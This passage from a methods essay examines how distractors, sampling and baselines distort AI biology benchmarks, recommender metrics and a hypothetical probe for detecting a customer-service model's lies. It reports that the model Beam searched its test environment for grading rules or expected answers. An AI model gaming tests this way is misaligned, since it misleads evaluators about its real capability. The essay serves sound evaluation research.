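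In its Claude 4 report, Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated because models had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%. The test was not saturated in the sense of being unable to tell better models from worse ones, but a developer could no longer cite scores below the expert average as reassurance.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) instead judges a model's risk against that of models already available. Before releasing the weights of Code World Model, its 32-billion-parameter programming model, Meta compared it with three open models. The new model scored at or below the level of the others, so Meta concluded that it added no frontier risk. The table shows three of the biology tests. In BioLP-Bench, a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol and explain it in its own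 words.

| Model | WMDP biology | Virology test, text questions | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 40.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 25.7% | 12.5% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 23.8% | 17.7% |

Llama and gpt-oss score almost the same on WMDP, but they are 13 points apart on the virology test and 9 points apart on BioLP-Bench. Code World Model comes last on the two multiple-choice tests, WMDP and the virology test, but second on BioLP-Bench, which is open-ended. It still scores well below gpt-oss on BioLP-Bench, so Meta's conclusion still holds, but the multiple-choice scores make Code World Model look weaker relative to the other models than the open-ended score does.

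Cues in the options make this kind of comparison less sensitive. With a blind baseline of b, two models that know fractions k₁ and k₂ of the answers differ in score by

(k₁ − k₂)(1 − b).

If b is 50%, roughly what the larger models scored on WMDP from the options alone, a real difference of 10 points shows up as 5. A model that is more dangerous than its rivals could then score about the same. The select-all format tends to widen the gaps between strong models, because small differences in accuracy on each statement multiply. On a private Meta biology test, Code World Model trailed the best model by 7 points on single-answer questions and by 13.5 on select-all questions. The two sets had different questions and wide margins of error, so this is only a rough illustration.

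Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) also judges risk relative to existing open models. It tests 13 models, including the company's own Beam, on the 107 questions without images in a new 279-question version of the virology test. Experts averaged 21.1% on these questions, while Beam scored 52% and the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. On a similar test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, compared with an expert reference of 31%.

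Beam scored highest on the pathogen test, but four other models were within a percentage point of it. Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it adds nothing material to what comparable open models already offer. That rating may well be right, but comparing Beam with similar models can't show whether the whole group has become dangerous. If each new release only has to match the previous ones, a high score is no longer a reason to restrict it.

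Both companies also corrected for answers that the scoring software misread. In Reflection AI's tests, some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the software treated those answers as missing until the company removed the sign. Meta used a language model to extract answers in the wrong format. Without such corrections, a capable model can look harmless. Reflection AI still counts refusals as wrong answers on the select-all tests and doesn't report them separately. This is a weakness in a report on open weights, since users can often train a model to stop refusing.

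Reflection AI and Zhang and colleagues both ran tests in Inspect, software from the UK government's AI Security Institute. As of mid-2025, Ho and Berg had found few published evaluations by government institutes. The British and American institutes had evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and a group of models they did not name.

### Tests without answer options

In Reflection AI's tests, the models' lead over experts remained when they had to write their own answers, which suggests that it doesn't come only from the answer options. On World-Class Biology, a set of 96 free-response questions, Beam scored 37.9%, while biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14%. A jury of three language models marked the answers using an expert's explanation and a rubric. All three jurors were also among the 13 models tested and could have favoured their own answers, but Beam was not a juror.

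Other tests check finished work. In one, models complete ten computer-based DNA design tasks, and a program checks the results. Three of the 13 models succeeded in every scored attempt, and 11 solved all ten tasks at least once in three tries, so this test is already close to saturated. It has no answer options that models could use as clues, but some models looked for other help. Beam, for example, searched the test environment for files that might contain the grading rules or expected answers. Reflection AI found that none of these searches turned up anything useful.

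Selecting the best of several attempts also raises scores. On a second set of ten tasks, Beam averaged 27.9%, but its best score in three attempts averaged 51.6%. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly and can tell which attempt was good. Otherwise it overstates the danger, just as picking the most accurate of five reconstructions overstates what a brain decoder can do.

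### Trials with people

A model's score doesn't measure how much the model would help a person. Zhang and colleagues had novices answer biology questions with and without access to language models. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% when they could also use models, compared with 22.2% for experts. Random guessing could have produced the 5.1%, so the internet alone seems to have helped little.

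The increase from 5.1% to 27.7% is more than fivefold in large part because of the select-all format. With six statements per question, it would correspond to a rise from 61% to 81% in accuracy on each statement. The ten people who took the multiple-choice tests saw the same options as the models. If a model gets an answer from a cue in the options, the novice can get that answer from the model, and it will be counted as help in the trial. On most of the tests, the best model did better alone than the novices did with its help, so the novices weren't getting everything they could from it.

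Reflection AI ran a smaller trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical laboratory project. Ten used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one person who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

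The company concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros support this, but the trial is too small to rule out help for a minority. When one person in a sample of ten does well, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If one capable person is enough to cause the harm, the single score of 56 may matter more than the median. The trial also had no group without AI.

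Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models during eight weeks in a real laboratory. The main outcome was completing three connected tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

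The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate benefit. The people with models were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A fivefold benefit like the one on the virology test is therefore unlikely for this kind of work, at least with models from mid-2025, though much stronger models have come out since.

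The laboratory trial also had something like distractors, because participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Nobody gave them a short list with the right answer on it. Participants who could use models submitted their first requests sooner than those who couldn't, but asked for the correct materials about as often.

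## Choosing and reporting distractors and baselines

Giving every system the same distractors makes their scores fairer to compare, even if the distractors inflate every score, because no system can score higher by happening to get easier items. But the same items can still suit one system's knowledge better than another's.

Suppose system A picks the target over a distractor 99% of the time when the two come from different categories, but only 50% of the time, which is chance, when they come from the same category. System B scores 85% when the categories differ and 75% when they match. Each system's overall score in pairwise identification depends on how many distractors share the target's category, as the brain decoders' scores did.

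| Distractors from the target's category | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 85.0% |
| One in ten (ten equal categories) | 94.1% | 84.0% |
| One in three (three equal categories) | 82.7% | 81.7% |
| Half (two equal categories) | 74.5% | 80.0% |
| All | 50.0% | 75.0% |

A scores higher than B when fewer than 36% of the distractors share the target's category. A is better at telling giraffes from aeroplanes, and B is better at finding one particular giraffe. A tester who reports only the 94% and 84% scores is comparing the systems on the first task, perhaps without realising it.

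### Ranking against a sample of wrong items

Researchers have studied such reversals most closely in recommender systems, programs that suggest films or products. A common test hides an item a user chose, has the system rank the whole catalogue for that user, and checks how high the hidden item ranks. To save time, many researchers rank it against only a small random sample of the catalogue. Rendle (2019), in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*, lists studies that drew 50 to 200 wrong items from catalogues of 2,000 to 2 million.

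*On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, by Krichene and Rendle, uses a small example to show how this can go wrong. Three recommenders, here called X, Y and Z, each rank 10,000 items in five tests. The score is average precision, which, with one right item per test, is the average of 1/rank for that item.

| Recommender | Rank of the right item in the five tests | Score, full catalogue | Score, 99 sampled wrong items |
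|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 |
| Y | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 |
| Z | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 |

Z is ten times better than the others on the full catalogue and worst on the sample. An item ranked 100th has 99 items ahead of it, and a random sample of 99 contains only about one of those. X therefore usually places the right item near the top of the short list, even though a user looking at the first ten suggestions would never see it. Z's one real success is already in second place, so sampling can barely improve its rank.

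The order changes with the sample size. With fewer than 50 sampled items, it is X, Z, Y. With about 200 it is X, Y, Z, and with about 500 it is Z, X, Y. Repeating the test doesn't correct the order, because these orders already come from average scores.

Pairwise identification doesn't have this problem. Rendle proves that its expected value is (n − r)/(n − 1) for an item ranked r-th of n, however many random distractors the tester draws. But it ranks X first even on the full catalogue, with a score of 0.99 against 0.84 for Z, because moving from 101st to 100th place raises the score as much as moving from second to first.

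The reversal also happened with real recommenders and film ratings from the MovieLens website, where the sampled scores would have made the worst system look best. Krichene and Rendle propose two corrections. The simpler one scales up the sampled rank. If the right item comes r̃-th in a list with m sampled items, its estimated rank in the catalogue is

r̂ = 1 + (n − 1)(r̃ − 1)/m,

and the tester computes the score from r̂. In the example, second place on the short list becomes an estimated 102nd place. The other correction chooses a score for each sampled rank so as to minimize a weighted sum of bias and variance, and someone has to set the weight.

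Both corrections produced the true order of the real systems more often than the raw scores did, but they also make scores noisier, so researchers have to repeat the test with several samples. The simple correction can still get the order wrong because it always treats first place on the short list as first place in the catalogue, and X's right item comes first in 37% of samples. With 99 sampled items, the corrected scores are about 0.38 for X, 0.27 for Y and 0.22 for Z, so Z is still last. Krichene and Rendle recommend avoiding sampling wherever possible.

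The full catalogue isn't automatically the right comparison set either, because it may include items the user would have liked but never saw, and these are faulty distractors. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, therefore compared rankings from ordinary logs with rankings from much fuller feedback. On MovieLens, the fuller feedback came from 51 users who said how much they wanted to watch each of many films. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

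When systems were scored on finding very interesting films in the top ten, the best τ was 0.29, with samples weighted towards popular films. The full catalogue gave 0.26 under the same settings, a difference well within the margin of error. For the top hundred, the full catalogue reached 0.43, uniform samples 0.36 and popularity-weighted samples 0.18. These results mostly support the advice against uniform sampling, but even the best agreement was weak. The system that ranked first by the users' own judgements ranked 40th of 97 on the logs. On a second dataset, of short videos, τ was negative with every design, so changing the distractors did not fix the test.

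### When rankings hold

Other changes to a test hardly affect how models rank. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether cues in the answer options explain language models' leaderboard rankings. They searched six sets of commonsense questions for pairs in which each question's right answer meant the same as one of the other's distractors. They then gave both questions in a pair the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", with a different right answer for each. A model that ignores the questions and always picks "the rain" gets exactly one of the two right, so it can't score above 50% by using the options alone.

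This gave 820 questions. The ranking of 12 models on these questions correlated with their ranking on the original questions at τ = 0.88 when the prompt included five worked examples and 0.91 when it included ten, so only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order. This is good evidence that cues in the options didn't determine the ranking. It is weaker evidence about distractors in general, because the new wrong options were close copies of old ones and probably no harder to reject.

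In their BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues found that removing questions with shortcuts did not change how ten models ranked on 12 benchmarks. Removing questions with two or more writing errors, such as unclear wording or implausible distractors, moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. The rankings changed more than when questions were removed at random, but the top three models had started within 1.3 points of each other.

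Removing the options can change model rankings further. When Chandak and colleagues had models write their own answers to MMLU-Pro questions, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in the rankings while several GPT models rose, perhaps because OpenAI tunes its models for conversation.

No mix of distractors can reverse the ranking of two systems if one is at least as good as the other on every kind. The ranking also holds if the systems differ only in their level of the same ability, because in the signal-detection formula a higher d′ gives higher accuracy at every list length and every level of similarity below 1. Two sizes of the same model may come close to meeting this condition. Reversals are more likely between systems built in different ways, or when the tester used one of them to filter the distractors. Testers can check whether a ranking could reverse by scoring each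 kind of distractor separately, as in the first and last rows of the table for A and B.

### The claim, the pool and the number of options

A report on an identification test should start by stating the claim and its intended comparison set in a sentence or two, because readers can't tell whether a score is inflated without them. Developers of a general benchmark don't have to list all its uses, but naming the main one shows readers which others need separate evidence. Developers should write the claim down before they see the results.

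The report should also describe the candidate pool, the rule for drawing distractors from it and the number of options. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that the decoder iCNN's reconstructions of imagined pictures scored 66% with human raters and 42% in an automatic comparison, with chance at 50% in both. The automatic figure excludes the concept words. A reader who saw only the two percentages might conclude that they came from different decoders.

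Publishing the pool is riskier than describing it. In a virology test, a list of plausible mistakes next to the right procedure could help someone do dangerous work. Developers can also train on a public pool, and even without the answer key, a model could learn that an item that appears in hundreds of lists is probably a distractor. Testers can prevent this by using every item equally often as a target and as a distractor, as in Balepur and Rudinger's paired questions.

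*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, puts high-level findings and study limitations in a public tier, in-depth methods in a tier for trusted networks, and private datasets in a tier for private disclosure. A short description of the distractors can usually be public. For example, a report could say that virologists wrote three wrong options per question and two others confirmed that they were wrong, without revealing anything hazardous. But outsiders have to trust this description unless an independent evaluator sees the distractor pool.

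Another solution is for the independent evaluator to hold the questions. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US standards agency NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

### A curve instead of one score

Plotting accuracy against the number of options, with separate curves for random and similar distractors, can show whether two systems would swap ranks with more or harder options, which a single score can't show.

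Probes and brain decoders score each option separately, so testers can plot accuracy against the number of options with very little extra work. They find the share of the whole pool that each target beats, then use Zheng's formula to calculate the accuracy for any number of options. When a language model reads the whole list, testers have to run the test again at each list length. Three or four lengths are probably enough to show a trend.

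Similarity is harder, because testers can measure it in many ways and could pick one that makes the curve look good. It's safer to use a few levels that readers can check, such as "random", "same category" and "same category and period".

Leaderboards need one number, but a curve of scores across distractor settings lets each developer advertise the point it prefers. Testers can address this by naming the headline point in advance, using the number and similarity of distractors that most closely match the claim being tested.

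### Blind, control and human baselines

The blind baseline shows how much the options alone reveal about the answer. Prompting a model without the question takes less compute than the main test, and training a small classifier on the options adds a little more. Even the classifier's score is only a minimum estimate of what the options reveal, as Chandak and colleagues point out, because a better classifier might find cues that this one missed.

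A high blind baseline can make a test look worse than it is, because models may have inferred the question from the answer choices. When the BenchMarker audit excluded such cases, the share of TruthfulQA questions with a suspected shortcut fell from 83% to 6%. Testers should therefore report the blind baseline beside the score instead of subtracting it.

The control baseline depends on the claim, and may be an untrained network or a vector for an unrelated concept. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a common scale for their control, in which the decoder runs again on brain activity from a different picture:

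(real score − control score)/(real score − chance level).

Suppose a decoder scores 90% in a two-option test, where chance is 50%. Its score falls to 50% when it is given activity from a random other picture, but only to 85% when the other picture is from the same category. Dividing each drop by the decoder's original 40-point margin above chance gives 1 for the first control and 0.125 for the second, so only an eighth of the decoder's success above chance depends on the individual picture.

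Running a trained system on different inputs takes little compute, but training a probe or autoencoder again on an untrained network can take as much compute as the original experiment. A tester can also choose a control that is too weak to be a real test. Readers can judge this only if the report explains why the control should lack the property.

Human scores show whether the options are hard for people who know the subject. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that most comparisons between people and models need to be more rigorous and to report more openly how researchers tested the people, and they provide a checklist. The people should at least see the same options as the model, because a score from an open-ended version measures something else.

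Testing human experts takes more time than anything else on the list. At 20 minutes a question, 300 expert-level questions take each expert 100 hours. A random sample of 100 questions would take about 33 hours and estimate that expert's score with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. For many claims, human scores aren't worth the time. For example, people can't see a network's internal activity, so their scores measure only how much a reader can tell from the texts, not how well a probe reads that activity.

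### Faulty distractors

Readers can't tell whether a model scoring 90% has room to improve unless the report gives the rate of faulty distractors. If experts check 200 random questions and find a second right answer in 10% of them, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The rate can rise when testers try to make a benchmark harder. The BenchMarker audit flagged more than one right answer in 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an atomic number changes, and its options include both "zero" and "does not change".

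The audit attributes the rise to the distractors that a language model wrote for MMLU-Pro, but the larger number of distractors could explain it. Suppose each distractor independently has the same chance of being right. If 10% of questions with three distractors have at least one that is right, then 27% of questions with nine would. The machine-written distractors may therefore be no worse individually than the originals, which is a reason to report the rate per distractor as well as per question.

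Experts may disagree about whether a distractor is wrong, and automatic checks are even less reliable. The best model in the audit agreed with human annotators on 82% of judgements about writing errors, while answering "no error" every time would have matched 74%. A report should therefore state how often checkers disagreed. Testers shouldn't delete every disputed question, because that could remove the hardest valid ones.

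### Existing guidance

The oldest rules for writing multiple-choice questions come from teachers and examination boards. The audit's 19-rule rubric requires exactly one right answer, plausible distractors and options in numerical order, and discourages "none of the above". Educators call a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules. Researchers who build benchmarks are often less strict, and 23% of 39 multiple-choice datasets in the audit's survey reported no quality control. Balepur and colleagues also recommend scoring methods that discourage guessing, and item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty from the answers of test-takers of different abilities. These rules help with writing single questions, but researchers draw the distractors for a probe or decoder from a pool, and a well-written item can still be a poor distractor for a given claim.

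Among researchers' checklists, the one by Zhang and colleagues is most similar to the list here. It covers the number of alternatives, the sampling rule, the share of distractors from the target's category, a control baseline and a fixed rule for selecting outputs. They applied its ten items to ten published studies, and none reported all of them in a form readers could check. They added the distractor rule after their first round of scoring, so the result is better evidence of common practice than of carelessness.

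*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting dangerous capability evaluations in developers' model reports. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. Experts from government, companies, universities and civil society helped develop the standard, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares recent reports with it.

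Official guidance is newer and more general. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) asks evaluators to state the evaluation's purpose and context of use, and to document its metrics, datasets and protocols. An intended comparison set would fit under purpose and context, and a sampling rule under the documentation of datasets and protocols. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) explicitly leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret its results, the two stages where distractors matter most.

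NIST also published a statistical method in February 2026 and illustrated it with 22 models on three benchmarks. In many cases the method measures the uncertainty of a score more precisely than current techniques. But a small margin of error for one set of questions doesn't show how the score would change with other distractors. System A's 94% could be accurate to a tenth of a point even though A scores 50% within a category.

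### The list applied to a probe

Suppose a company announces that a probe can detect when its customer-service model lies, with 97% accuracy in pairwise identification. The company and all the numbers here are invented.

The claim is about lies to customers, so the intended comparison set is truthful replies to the same kinds of customer. The company generated the lies by instructing the model to promise refunds that it knew the customer wouldn't get. It drew the truthful replies at random from 40,000 ordinary conversations, mostly about opening hours and deliveries.

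The company then repeats the test with truthful replies about refunds, and trains a new probe on such replies so that the comparison is fair. The blind baseline is a classifier that uses only the customer's message, and the control baseline is one that uses only the reply's word frequencies. Support staff read the same pairs of replies and pick the lie.

| Truthful replies | Probe | Customer's message only | Word frequencies | Staff |
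|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97% | 91% | 95% | 72% |
| About refunds | 78% | 52% | 74% | 61% |

A classifier that never saw the reply scored 91%, so most of the 97% came from the topic. With refund replies, the topic no longer helps, and the probe beats word frequencies by 4 points. This is weak evidence that the model's activity reveals more about lying than its words do. To find out whether it does, the company would need a larger test, or lies and truths with closer wording. The staff scored 61%, which suggests that people find the remaining differences in wording hard to notice.

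The number of options also matters, because a supervisor would want to find one lie among many replies. If the evidence is normally distributed, a probe that scores 97% on pairs of replies gives the lie the highest score among 100 replies 56% of the time. A probe that scores 78% on pairs does so about 10% of the time.

Finally, the company checks 100 of the supposedly truthful refund replies against customers' accounts and finds that eight are also lies. If the probe can only guess on pairs containing such replies, its accuracy on the other pairs is (0.78 − 0.08 × 0.5)/0.92, or 80%. The mislabeled distractors lowered the score by about 2 points, while the random ones had raised it by 17.

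The company could now report that its probe distinguishes a false promise from a truthful reply about refunds roughly four times in five, and that counting words does nearly as well. It can publish the sampling rule and the table without releasing the customers' conversations.
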